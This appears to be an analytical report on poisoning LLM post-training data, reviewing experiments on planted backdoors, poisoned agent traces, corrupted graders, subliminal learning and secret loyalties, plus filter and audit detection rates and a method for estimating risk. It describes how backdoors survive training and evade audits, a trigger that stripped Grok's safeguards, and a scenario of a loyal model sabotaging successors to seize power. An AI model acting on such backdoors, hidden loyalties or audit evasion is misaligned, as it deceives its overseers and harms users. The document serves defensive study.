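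Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, found the opposite for an attack that works without a cue. The attack gave models a more favourable opinion of a chosen person, country or religion, and its effect depended on the share of poisoned data: 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. A reader's comment on the post offers a likely explanation. Clean examples would weaken a general bias by showing the model behaving normally in situations where the bias would appear, but they would do little to weaken a backdoor because they don't contain its cue. Both results could then be correct, but this explanation comes from comparing two very different set-ups, not from an experiment.

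If the explanation is right, synthetic data dilutes only some attacks. In the invented pipeline from earlier, people wrote 20,000 SFT examples and models wrote a million. Even if every human example carried the same deliberate bias, it would appear in only about 2% of the set and probably have little effect. But fifty poisoned human examples that shared a cue might work almost as well as they would have without the synthetic data.

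### Survival through later training

A backdoor is useful to an attacker only if it survives later training. Souly and colleagues tested this on a small scale by further training poisoned versions of GPT-3.5-turbo on examples of correct behaviour, and 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. Similar training cut it almost to zero in Pythia-6.9B, an open model. But these examples taught the model to answer German questions in English, nearly the reverse of the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know the planted behaviour may have no such examples.

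Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then put the models through clean SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The backdoor made an agent run a command the attacker had chosen. In the largest model, with one type of cue, the backdoor worked 92.0% of the time after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With another type of cue, the final rate was only 10.5%.

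A prompt counts as a success in these rates if the agent runs the command in any of 32 attempts. That makes sense for an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but a rate of 92.7% could mean that as few as 8% of attempts succeed. The final rate rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. This trend is worrying for frontier models, though three small models are weak evidence about much larger ones.

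Part of the difference from the first study is the amount of poison. Hu and colleagues' main experiment used about 100 million poisoned tokens, nearly 240 times as many as the 250 documents contained. They also tried a rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in the 250 documents. The attack's success rate on the largest model stayed above zero, so a small amount of poison can partly survive post-training.

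### Poisoned records of agents' work

Developers often fine-tune agents on traces, which are step-by-step records of earlier attempts at a task. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) added traces in which an agent leaked a user's confidential information after a cue. For customer-service tasks, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 4,000 traces. With 40 poisoned traces the attack never worked, with 80 it worked 1.0% of the time, and with 100 it worked 97.1% of the time. A developer who had tested only 80 poisoned traces could easily have concluded, wrongly, that 100 would also have little effect.

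For web browsing, the dataset had 45,000 items. The attack began to have an effect at 225 poisoned items and reached 99.1% at 454. About 100 should have been enough here too if the required number were fixed, or about 1,125 if the required share were fixed. The actual number fell between these, but the tasks and cues also differed, so we can't tell from this result whether the number or the share matters.

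Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned traces, the attack's success rate was 47% for a model with 3 billion parameters and about 99.7% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The poisoned agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean data, so performance tests did not reveal the poisoning.

Reinforcement learning didn't remove the backdoor either. Boisvert and colleagues trained a poisoned agent on 200 clean tasks and rewarded it for completing them. Its task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack's success rate stayed at 99.6%. The cue never appeared in these tasks, so the planted behaviour never occurred and the reward could not discourage it. Even if the cue had appeared, an agent that leaked the data and then finished the task would have received the full reward.

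### Preference labels and attacks at two stages

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked the effect of poisoned SFT data through later preference training. Their SFT set had 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of those refusals (2%) was enough to make the model comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained a cue. Clean preference training then brought that rate close to zero, whether it used DPO or a reward model with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm of classic RLHF.

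The backdoor had not disappeared completely, because it made a second attack easier. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, poisoning the labels on 2% of the preference pairs was enough by itself to produce a 100% success rate. If the attacker had also poisoned 0.5% of the refusals, or about 23 examples, 1% of the pairs was enough. Reward models were harder to exploit. Poisoning 5% of a reward model's training pairs had almost no effect alone, but combined with poisoned SFT data, it worked in the larger models, though not in the smallest.

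The strong results come from one attacker who used the same cue at both stages, although Sanderson and colleagues describe this as collaboration between attackers. When separate attackers each used their own cue in an 8-billion-parameter model, the attacks didn't reinforce each other. If both cues appeared in a prompt, the model behaved much as it did with the DPO attacker's cue alone. In the version with a reward model, neither attack had much effect. Two dishonest annotators who don't know about each other are therefore a smaller threat than one party with access to both stages, such as a vendor that sells both example answers and preference labels.

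Clean DPO removed the backdoor here but left it untouched in Hu and colleagues' experiment, even though both teams took their preference pairs from the same public collection on harmless behaviour. Those pairs train a model to refuse harmful requests, which directly contradicts a backdoor that makes it comply but has little to do with one that makes an agent run a command. Later training seems to remove a backdoor when it happens to teach the opposite behaviour, and otherwise may leave the backdoor in place. The GPT-3.5-turbo and customer-service experiments also fit this pattern.

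### Corrupted graders

Reinforcement learning with automatic checks uses a grader rather than preference labels, and that grader can be corrupted. *Insider Training*, a preprint from the London research programme LASR Labs that has not yet been peer reviewed, tests the effect of doing so. Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B to give shorter answers, using a grader that also rewarded praise for a chosen country or animal. A quarter of the 500 training prompts gave the model an opening to mention that target.

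After 120 training steps, the model preferred the target in more than 40% of comparisons, up from about 20%. An SFT attack with the same aim needed to poison 75% of a set of 10,000 examples. The two poisoned shares aren't directly comparable, because the corrupted grader scored every attempt, not only those on the poisoned prompts. Still, the experiment supports the concern about the altered rubric in the acidosis example.

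The attack also had practical limits. Scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by 10 to 15 points, which a developer would probably notice, although training for short answers may have caused part of the drop. Draganov and colleagues built the grader for the attack, with separate scores for brevity and praise. The experiment therefore shows that a suitable reward exists, but not that a general-purpose LLM judge with a hidden aim would produce it.

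### Behaviour that takes more data to learn

Gibberish and a change of language are easy for a model to learn. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tried a more complex behaviour called secret loyalty, in which a model covertly favours a particular person or group. They trained Qwen2.5 models to encourage users to take extreme, harmful action on behalf of one politician, but only under narrow conditions, and to behave normally otherwise.

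The loyalty worked in about 70% of conversations that met its conditions, at all three model sizes from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Training it took about 60,000 conversations. With the same training method, a simple backdoor worked every time after 896 examples, so the loyalty needed about 67 times as much data for a weaker result. Some of the 60,000 conversations taught the model when not to act on the loyalty. A model trained without them misbehaved in 22% of conversations where the conditions were absent, compared with 1.5% for the model trained on the full set.

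Even for the simple backdoor, training it to stay inactive without the cue took more data than getting it to work. At around 1,000 examples it fired on 21% of inputs without the cue, and this rate fell to 1% only after 16,000. An attacker who supplies just enough data for the behaviour to appear may therefore produce a model that also shows it in ordinary use, which could expose the attack.

Lamerton and Roger then diluted the poison with ordinary conversations, to 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the data. The loyalty appeared in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of suitable conversations respectively, differences small enough to be due to chance. In every run, they kept the number of times the model saw a poisoned example at about 48,000. The result is consistent with the number of poisoned examples mattering more than their share of the data. But they did not test whether a smaller number would be enough,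 so the figure of 250 documents can't be assumed to apply to behaviour like this.

| Point of entry | Experiment | Model | Poisoned items | Share | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion parameters | 250 documents | 0.00016–0.0035% of tokens | Gibberish after the cue at every size |
| Pre-training | Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | About 100 million tokens | 0.1% | Planted command on 92.7% of prompts within 32 attempts |
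| SFT | Souly and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | 50–90 examples | 0.05–9% | Language switch in over 80% of cases |
| SFT on agent traces | Boisvert and colleagues | 7 billion | 100 traces | 2.5% | Data leak in 97.1% of tasks |
| SFT, complex behaviour | Lamerton and Roger | 7 billion | About 48,000, counting repeats | 3.1–12.5% | Loyalty in 55.5–64.5% of suitable conversations |
| Preference data for DPO | Sanderson and colleagues | 1.7 billion | No count given | 2% of pairs | Compliance with every harmful request tested |
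| Grader in reinforcement learning | Draganov and colleagues | 12 billion | 125 prompts and the grader | 25% of prompts | Target preferred in over 40% of comparisons, up from about 20% |

### How synthetic data changes exposure

Replacing human writers with a model removes some opportunities for attack. Annotators can't poison examples they don't write or review, and a stolen contractor account is less useful to an attacker if the vendor has less work to offer. But the developer then depends on the teacher model and on everything that can influence it.

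A compromised teacher model can poison a dataset even if it rarely shows the planted behaviour. Suppose one teacher writes all million SFT examples in the invented pipeline and shows the behaviour in one answer out of 10,000. The dataset then contains 100 poisoned examples, more than it took to poison GPT-3.5-turbo in Souly and colleagues' tests. To match that, a human attacker would have to write 100 of the 20,000 human examples, or one in 200. But if the teacher's bad behaviour depends on a cue that never appears in the prompts, its answers will look normal, and the student may have nothing harmful to imitate.

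Outsiders can also poison agent training data through the teacher. In another of Boisvert and colleagues' experiments, the attacker had no access to the dataset and controlled only a tool or website that the teacher used while collecting traces. The teacher followed instructions hidden there, and its traces became training data. When 200 of the 4,000 traces were affected, the student leaked data in every customer-service task that contained the same hidden instructions. In web tasks, with 2.3% of traces affected, it leaked data 91.7% of the time. Untrained models also obeyed the instructions in 17% and 41% of cases respectively, so the training made an existing weakness much worse. The web traces had passed two rounds of checks by other models before training.

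A student model can even pick up a teacher model's traits from text with no visible connection to those traits. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. They gave a teacher a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers picked up the trait, but only if it started from the same base model as the teacher.

A simplified version of their mathematical argument shows why the base model matters. Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights, and the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$. If the student takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs on any prompts at all, with squared error as the measure, its own weights change by

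$$\Delta_S = \eta \, J^{\top} J \, \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta \, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $J$ describes how the outputs on those prompts respond to changes in the weights. The second expression can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change and usually moves towards it, whatever the prompts are about. If the two models started from different weights, the same change can mean something else entirely in each, and the argument fails.

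Schrodi and colleagues (2025) later reported that the effect is fragile and that rewording the prompts usually suppresses it. Draganov and colleagues' SFT attack, a variant in which the text also had to be brief, needed a very high share of poisoned data. Neither result is evidence that a few stray examples from a compromised teacher would pass on a trait in this way.

The requirement for a shared base model also offers less protection than it seems to. It can protect a developer that trains on another company's outputs, as NVIDIA did with text from DeepSeek's models. But when a developer distils its own specialists into a general model, the specialists usually start from the same weights as the student, which learns only from their ratings. Cloud and colleagues didn't test this kind of distillation, so whether a backdoor would pass through it is unknown. A different base model isn't always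 enough, either. The attack in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* worked on GPT-4.1, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, apparently through another mechanism, which the paper leaves unexplained.

### What filters catch

Judging a filter requires knowing both the share of poisoned items it catches and the share of clean items it flags by mistake. A filter that flags items at random would flag both at the same rate, so a high catch rate means little unless the false-alarm rate is much lower.

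| Defence | Material | Poison caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AprielGuard, a safety screening model | Web traces that the attacker altered directly | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| AprielGuard | Web traces from a teacher that met hidden instructions | 69.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a safety screening model | Customer-service traces that the attacker altered directly | 7.8% | 51.8% |
| LLM judge (GPT-5 mini) | Three sets of prompts for the corrupted grader | 7–23% | 0–16% |
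| Word frequency | The same three sets | 6–32% | 1–3% |
| Similarity of meaning | The same three sets | 6–68% | 0–1% |
| Random removal of about 10% | The same three sets | 7–8% | 11–12% |
| Detector that analyses changes in the weights | Finished agents from a poisoned base model | 100% | 97–100% |

The first three rows and the last come from Boisvert and colleagues, and the others from Draganov and colleagues. Boisvert and colleagues also tried two other screening models, Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard, which caught at most 1% of the poisoned traces. Safety models look for content that is harmful in itself, but the same call to an outside service can be legitimate in one task and a data leak in another. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, by contrast, flagged half of the clean customer-service traces because they contained addresses and card numbers.

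The best result for a screening model was 69.3% with no false alarms, on traces that still contained the hidden instructions. But what matters for a simple backdoor is how many poisoned items remain. If a filter catches a fraction $t$ of them, and an attacker needs $N$ to get through, the attacker has to plant

$$\frac{N}{1-t}$$

If a filter catches half of the poisoned items, an attacker must plant twice as many to get the same number through, and if it catches 90%, ten times as many. AprielGuard would have left about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned web traces, so the attacker would have needed 3.3 times as many. Boisvert and colleagues conclude that the attack would still succeed, because 225 poisoned items were enough to have some effect in their direct attack. But 225 was the smallest number with any effect, and it took 454 for the attack to work almost every time, so the filtered data might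 have produced a much weaker backdoor.

Statistical filters compare a suspect dataset with one that is known to be clean. Draganov and colleagues tested one that looks for unusually common words and one that looks for groups of items with unusually similar meanings. The similarity filter caught 68% of the prompts about the animal but only 6 to 11% of those about the country. Countries come up far more often in ordinary data, so extra mentions of one are harder to spot. On SFT data that never openly mentioned the target, the word-frequency filter, the similarity filter and the LLM judge caught 2 to 16% of the examples, compared with the 10% that random removal would catch.

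These filters also wrongly flag clean datasets on unusual subjects. Draganov and colleagues set the word-frequency filter to flag 10% of clean items, but it flagged 77.6% of a set of harmless examples that teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. The similarity filter flagged 13.6%, much closer to its target. Developers combine dozens of specialised datasets, so they have to calibrate a filter separately for each one, using trusted data from the same field.

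Lamerton and Roger had better results with an LLM monitor. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each mixture were. When 12.5% of a mixture was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of five were, and at 3.125%, one of three. They don't report how many poisoned conversations the monitor missed, but if each sample contained the expected number, it caught between a third and a half of them and wrongly flagged about 2% of the clean ones.

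They argue that even one correctly flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. That may be true when 3% of the data is poisoned, but a simple backdoor can work with a much smaller share. Suppose a developer runs the same monitor on 100,000 examples, of which 100 are poisoned, and it catches 40% of the poisoned examples with a false-alarm rate of 2%. It would flag 40 poisoned examples and about 2,000 clean ones, so only about 2% of the flagged examples would be poisoned. Removing them all would leave 60 poisoned examples, which could still be enough to create the backdoor. The loyalty's training data was also unusually easy to recognise, since it openly encouraged violence.

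*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports that some poisoned data keeps its effect even after strong filtering.

### What audits of the finished model catch

A developer can also look for a backdoor after training. In Boisvert and colleagues' tests, the weight-based detector Watch the Weights flagged every poisoned case, but also nearly all the clean ones. The detector relies on a calibration set to define normal behavior, and the set they used for customer service differed too much from the agent's real tasks. A better set might have improved the result, but a developer who buys or downloads a base model may not have one. Two screening models that monitored the agent during use did little to stop the attack. On the web tasks, the better one reduced the attack's success rate from 91.7% to 84.6%.

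Lamerton and Roger audited their disloyal models by conversation alone, using five techniques that ranged from asking direct questions to starting an answer and letting the model finish it. Auditors who didn't know which politician the model favoured detected nothing in any model, even when they knew what triggered the favouritism. When auditors knew the politician, direct questions to the 7-billion-parameter model worked 17% of the time, the highest rate for any technique, but no technique exceeded 3.3% on the models with diluted poison.

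Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, also had difficulty detecting the loyalty. When told both the politician and the conditions, it brought out the loyal behaviour in 40 to 50% of conversations with the main models. But an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of cases, so the auditor's result was weak evidence of tampering. Across 300 audits of the diluted models, the behaviour appeared three times. The loyalty was hard to find partly because it didn't work reliably outside conversations like those in the training data, which would also make it less useful to an attacker.

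An auditor could run the same tests for every pairing of a plausible person with a plausible condition and compare the results. With 50 people, 50 conditions and 20 conversations per pairing, testing for one kind of backdoor would take 50,000 conversations. Methods that examine a model's internal activity may take less computation. Lamerton and Roger cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who detected simple planted backdoors with linear probes (small classifiers trained on that activity). Nobody has reported trying such probes on the secret-loyalty models.

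## Assessing poisoning risk when the data mix is unknown

The researchers who ran the poisoning experiments knew exactly what was in their datasets. Someone judging a commercial model, such as a government buyer or an outside auditor, usually has only a list of data sources without numbers. They can still roughly estimate the poisoning risk, because it depends mostly on how many items an attacker could place and how many of those the checks would catch. The human share of the data, which is hard to establish, has little effect on the estimate.

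### Five steps

1. List everyone who can write to the training data or to a grader, separately for each stage.
2. Estimate how many items each of them could place.
3. Apply a range of catch rates to get the number of poisoned items that survive the checks.
4. Compare the survivors with the numbers that changed a model's behaviour in experiments.
5. Ask whether later training would remove the effect, or whether an audit would find it.

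Each training stage needs its own list of who could poison its data because, as Sanderson and colleagues point out, the stages draw on different sources, any of which may be untrustworthy. A typical list would include the experts who write tasks, the reviewers who can edit them, vendor staff with access to the files, and anyone who has stolen a password from one of these people. It would also include the makers of any teacher model, and the developer's own staff if they can change a rubric or a judge's instructions.

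Users are another possible source of poisoned data. *AI Integrity*, a report by Banerjee and Aarne (2026) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how attackers could provoke bad answers from a chatbot and then give them a thumbs-up. If the developer trains on these ratings, the attackers don't need access to the developer's systems.

Banerjee and Aarne say an attacker needs insider access to poison most other post-training data, because the sources are private. This is right only if "insider" includes every contractor a vendor has approved and anyone who has bought such a contractor's account. Souly and colleagues also say attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but that the feasibility of doing so in practice is less well studied. Step 2 therefore has no published numbers, and the assessor has to ask for them or assume them.

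### A worked estimate

Suppose 300 people supply the 30,000 human items in the invented pipeline, 100 each, and one of them is malicious. All of that person's items are SFT examples that teach the same response to the same cue. If the checks catch half of them, 50 survive, and even at a 90% catch rate ten do.

A 90% catch rate is optimistic for an automatic filter alone, since the best data filter in the tests by Boisvert, Draganov and their colleagues caught 69%. Human review could make up some of the difference. If a reviewer caught half of the poisoned items and a filter then caught 69% of the rest, together they would stop about 85%.

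The two catch rates lead to very different outcomes. Fifty examples are at the lower end of what it took to poison GPT-3.5-turbo, and ten are far below that. The equation that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama experiments gives a backdoor success rate of about 85% for 50 surviving examples and about 4% for ten. This is an extrapolation, because the invented SFT set is ten times as large as any they tested. More complicated behaviour takes more poisoned examples. The customer-service agents began to leak data reliably only at about 100 poisoned traces, so even 50 survivors would probably be too few for that attack.

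The answer to step 5 depends on whether later training happens to teach the opposite of the planted behaviour. Safety training probably does this if the cue makes the model comply with harmful requests. If the cue makes a coding agent install a particular software package, the assessor should assume the backdoor survives.

Dave Banerjee proposes a further check in an essay that preceded the IAPS report. A developer with a tamper-proof copy of its training data could run all of it through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour. Because the trigger would be somewhere in the data, this could reveal both the backdoor and what activates it. Banerjee expects the check to take a lot of compute, which is true for pre-training data, but for post-training data it may be affordable. The invented pipeline has 1.07 million prompts. At 5,000 tokens per answer and $5 per million tokens, answering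 all of them again would cost about $27,000, compared with the $11 million the developer paid for the human data.

A person, or more likely an LLM judge, would still have to recognise the bad answers. Banerjee thinks this is manageable because only a few kinds of planted behaviour are truly dangerous. The check would also miss a cue that never appears in the data. In one experiment he describes, researchers trained a model to behave like the good Terminator of the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, it adopted the goals of the evil Terminator of the first film, which is set in that year. The connection came from what the model had already learned about the films.

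All of these numbers apply only if there is a malicious contributor, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of how common such contributors are. If one contributor in 1,000 is malicious, a group of 300 has a 26% chance of including at least one. If the rate is one in 10,000, the chance is 3%. An assessor can leave out this probability and report what would happen if there were an attacker, as security reviews usually do.

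### Changing the human share

If the developer cuts the model-written SFT examples from 1,000,000 to 100,000 and changes nothing else, the human share of all items rises from 2.8% to 17.6%. With a 50% catch rate, 50 poisoned examples still survive.

If the number of poisoned examples determines whether an attack works, as it seems to for simple backdoors, the change makes almost no difference. The Llama equation gives a success rate of about 85% for both datasets.

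If an attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the data, the risk goes up, because that share rises from 0.005% to 0.03%. But the experiment in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* that suggests the share is what matters used datasets that were 40% poisoned, more than a thousand times 0.03%. That kind of attack might work with much less poisoned data, but one contributor in 300 would be a threat only if it worked with a tiny fraction of the share tested.

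An assessor learns very little about poisoning risk from finding out that a model's data are 18% human instead of 3%. The absolute amount of human data is more informative, because a developer that bought 300,000 human items instead of 30,000 would need either more contributors, any of whom could be malicious, or more items from each.

### When the survivors become seeds

The estimate changes if the developer reuses human items. Suppose the checks catch 90% of the malicious items, and a model then rewrites each of the ten survivors into 50 variants. This produces 500 new examples. With $k$ items placed, a catch rate of $t$, and $v$ variants per seed, the number of poisoned examples in the final set is

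$$S = k\,(1-t)\,(1 + v\,c)$$

where $c$ is the carry-over rate, the fraction of variants in which the planted cue and behaviour are still intact. It is unknown how often poison carries over. If $c$ is 8%, there are 40 poisoned variants and ten originals, so the good filter leaves as much poison as the bad one did without reuse. If $c$ is 100%, there are 510.

The rate probably varies a lot between attacks. A model that rewrites a question might drop an odd phrase that looks like a typo. But in the acidosis example, a model that changes the patient's weight will likely keep a criterion that rewards giving the full dose at once, because it has been instructed to adapt the rubric rather than check whether it is correct.

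Reuse can also help the developer remove poisoned data. If all 50 variants of a seed are poisoned and a filter has only a 10% chance of flagging each one, the filter has a 99.5% chance of flagging at least one. This figure is somewhat high because it treats the variants as independent, although they resemble each other. A developer that has recorded which seed each variant came from can then remove the whole group. Without that record, it removes about five variants and trains on the other 45.

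### Which unknowns matter most

The table starts from 100 malicious items, a 50% catch rate and no reuse, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Unknown | Range | Surviving poisoned items |
|---|---|---|
| Items one attacker can place | 10 to 30,000 | 5 to 15,000 |
| Catch rate against deliberate poison | 99% to 3% | 1 to 97 |
| Reuse of seeds | None, to 50 variants each with full carry-over | 50 to 2,550 |
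| Integrity of teachers and graders | Intact, to a teacher that misbehaves in one answer out of 10,000 | 50 to 100 |
| Human share | 2.8% to 17.6% | 50 in both cases |

The number of items per attacker has the widest range because it depends on who the attacker is. A contributor under a strict limit might place ten, while an intruder with the right access to the vendor's files could in principle alter all 30,000. Altering that many would probably be noticed, but altering 1,000 might not be.

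Poisoning risk depends on how often filters catch deliberate poison from competent attackers. Developers that measure their filters have usually tested them against spam, duplicates and honest mistakes, so a high catch rate in those tests is weak evidence that the filters would stop a deliberate attack.

Ranking teachers and graders fourth is debatable. If a compromised teacher misbehaved in one answer out of 100 instead of one in 10,000, about 5,000 of its bad answers would survive, and teacher integrity would move up to second. It ranks lower here because few people can tamper with a teacher model, but an assessor worried about hostile governments should give it more weight. A corrupted grader doesn't fit into the table because it can change the model's behaviour without adding any items to the data.

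### Secret loyalties

The most alarming thing an attacker could achieve by poisoning data is to give a model a secret loyalty to a particular person, company or government. In *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which the research organisation Forethought labels a rough note, Tom Davidson imagines a company that has handed nearly all of its AI research to such a model. The model tampers with the training of its successors so that they share its loyalty, and they eventually become capable enough to seize power for the person they serve.

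The loyalty could be always active or triggered by a password. Davidson also describes a simpler attack, in which a password removes the model's safety limits and an insider uses the unrestricted model to plant a loyalty in later ones. He believes these attacks could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research and development, but that this would require much more capable models than existed when he wrote in January 2026. He wants researchers to start working on defences now so that they have been tested by then.

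Davidson prefers a three-part defence in which the company prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model for another, audits the trained model, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all its training data. Without that record, someone could add poisoned data that no auditor ever sees. He suspects that frontier companies currently do only the audits. In that case, he says, an attacker would probably find it easier to replace the model than to poison its data, so an assessor who looks only at data could miss the weakest point.

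Davidson guessed that black-box audits, which test a model only through its answers, could probably catch a secret loyalty today. Four months later, Lamerton and Roger published evidence against this. Their auditors found nothing unless they already knew whom the model favoured. But the models in that study misbehaved only under narrow conditions. Davidson may still be right about the loyalties that worry him most, because a model that pursued someone's interests all the time would give auditors many more chances to notice.

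Banerjee says the concern rests on two assumptions: that training can reliably give a model a chosen disposition, and that others would struggle to prove the model has it. He finds both plausible but is fairly uncertain. The existing experiment offers some support for each, but producing a loyalty that worked 70% of the time took about 60,000 conversations, twice the number of human items in the whole invented pipeline. Someone who controls the generation of synthetic data could do this, but a dishonest expert at a vendor couldn't without a much more efficient method.

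### Integrity as a security problem

Banerjee and Aarne treat poisoning as a problem of information security, which traditionally protects confidentiality, integrity and availability. They argue that companies already have good commercial reasons to keep their models available, and that RAND, an American research institute, has published a framework for keeping model weights confidential. There is no equivalent framework for integrity, which means that nobody has secretly changed the model or its data.

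Banerjee and Aarne consider governments the most likely attackers, because governments have the money, skill and strategic motive. They rank insiders next, including senior executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as part of their job. They think criminals are unlikely to poison training data, because ransom and data theft pay better. The Mercor breach, apparently a theft for extortion, fits this view.

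Banerjee and Aarne also warn that developers may check post-training data less thoroughly than web data, because they know that strangers try to poison the web but may underestimate the risk from people they have hired. Their report presents this as likely but cites no measurements. The claim is consistent with the published filtering methods, which mostly test for quality.

Even a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned data may not prevent a simple backdoor. By one calculation, an attacker could still plant one in a model trained on 100 trillion tokens by publishing about 287 million poisoned tokens, or 0.00029% of the total.

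The same arithmetic is much more encouraging for post-training. If an attacker needs 50 poisoned items to get past a filter that catches 99.9% of them, the attacker has to submit 50,000, more than all the human items in the invented pipeline. If the filter catches 99%, the attacker needs 5,000, the entire output of 50 contributors. Anyone can publish more text on the web, but a vendor's contributor can submit only so much before someone becomes suspicious. Filters that are nearly useless against web poisoning could therefore be enough against dishonest contributors, if developers can make them this accurate.

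### Reasons for doubt

Researchers also stress how much an attacker would still have to get right. Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they had not tested whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training. Vasilios Mavroudis, a member of the team, told Fortune of preliminary evidence that further training on clean, curated data weakens the poison (Nolan, 2025, *A small amount of bad data can ‘poison’ even the largest AI*). The main behaviour the team planted, writing gibberish, was also harmless.

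This objection is weaker than it was in 2025, because Hu and colleagues' backdoor has since survived a full sequence of clean post-training. But they used small models and controlled the pre-training data. Nobody has publicly shown that an outsider could get poisoned data past a real vendor and a frontier developer's filters and compromise the finished model.

Defenders also have the advantage of moving second. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. A developer that has kept the data can repeat the inspection whenever detection methods improve. The advantage shrinks if the attacker knows how the filters work and can test the poison against them. Banerjee and Aarne therefore suggest dividing work on the filters between separate teams so that no single person understands all of them, though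 they admit this would slow the work and could make the filters worse.

Banerjee adds that attackers face a trade-off between reach and secrecy. A backdoor that made a coding model write insecure code in every American project would do enormous damage, but he thinks testers would quite plausibly find it before release. A backdoor triggered by one obscure phrase is easier to hide, but it works only where the attacker can insert that phrase. This trade-off is a good reason to expect limited harm from simple backdoors for now. It may not hold once many AI agents based on the same model exchange messages, because an agent that encountered the phrase could pass it on to the others.

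Both sides could accept Mavroudis's proposal that companies treat data the way manufacturers treat parts, with more careful checks on suppliers, stricter filtering and more testing of the finished product.

### Known cases

There appears to be no confirmed public case of anyone deliberately poisoning a frontier model's post-training data. The closest known cases involve public text.

The best documented case is xAI's Grok 4. The security researcher Pliny the Liberator had posted so many prompts for getting around safety rules that, according to Banerjee, typing "!Pliny" made the model drop its safeguards. Banerjee attributes this to the posts on X in Grok's training data and considers it an accident. The case shows that a public cue can become a backdoor in a commercial model, although neither xAI nor Pliny planned one.

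Banerjee and Aarne report a case of deliberate poisoning from 2025, in which Pliny placed malicious text in public code repositories and DeepSeek's R1 learned from it to bypass its own safeguards. Pliny co-wrote the account they cite and has an interest in the claim. Banerjee's earlier essay says that, as far as he knew, there was no evidence of Pliny secretly poisoning public repositories. He may have learned more before the report came out, but it is best to treat the story as a claim until someone independent confirms it.

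Evidence for political poisoning is even weaker. Russia's Pravda network, about 150 websites, has published millions of articles that seem designed to be picked up by the programs that collect text for AI systems. Banerjee found no good evidence that these articles had changed a model through its training. In a preliminary study that he cites, only 5% of chatbot answers repeated the disinformation, mostly on subjects with few reliable sources. The chatbots had probably found the articles by searching the web.

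The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, describes a hidden trade in false data and backdoors for large AI models in China. The summary is machine-written and refers only to large models in general, so it is poor evidence about any particular model.

The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because a good backdoor stays inactive until someone uses the cue, and a developer that found one would have little reason to announce it. Users discovered Grok's weakness because the cue was the name of a well-known person.

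### What to request from a developer

An assessor should start by asking the developer for counts by source and stage: the number of items, the number of contributors, the largest number of items from any one contributor, and the number of variants made from each seed. The developer can share these counts without revealing the content of the data. Unlike a percentage of human data, they replace the least certain assumptions in the estimate.

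The assessor can next request provenance logs, which record who or which model made each item, when, from what seed, and any later changes. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping these logs in storage that nobody can overwrite and regularly checking that the data still match their digital fingerprints. For synthetic data, they consider it critical to record which model wrote each example, because subliminal learning works best when a model trains on its own outputs. They also want vendors to supply records of everyone who handled the data, but say researchers have yet to work out how vendors could prove these records are genuine. An assessor can test a log by picking 50 training items at random and asking the developer to trace each to its origin.

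Limits per contributor are easy to impose and reduce the damage one malicious contributor can do, but they require more contributors, which raises the chance that at least one is malicious. If the vendor in the example allows 30 items per person instead of 100, a malicious contributor gets only 15 past a filter with a 50% catch rate. By the Llama equation, the backdoor would then work about 20% of the time instead of 85%. But the vendor now needs 1,000 contributors instead of 300. If one in 1,000 people is malicious, the chance that the group includes at least one rises from 26% to 63%. The limit also has to apply to people rather than accounts, because an attacker who needs 100 items could place them through four purchased accounts.

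To measure the catch rate, the developer can plant harmless test items, such as 100 examples in which an odd phrase leads to a remark about the weather. Ideally, it submits them through ordinary contributor accounts so that the test also covers the vendor's reviewers. Before training starts, it removes any that got through. Banerjee and Aarne propose a similar test with known malicious samples, mainly to find out whether someone has tampered with a filter. Harmless items are safer because the developer may fail to remove them all.

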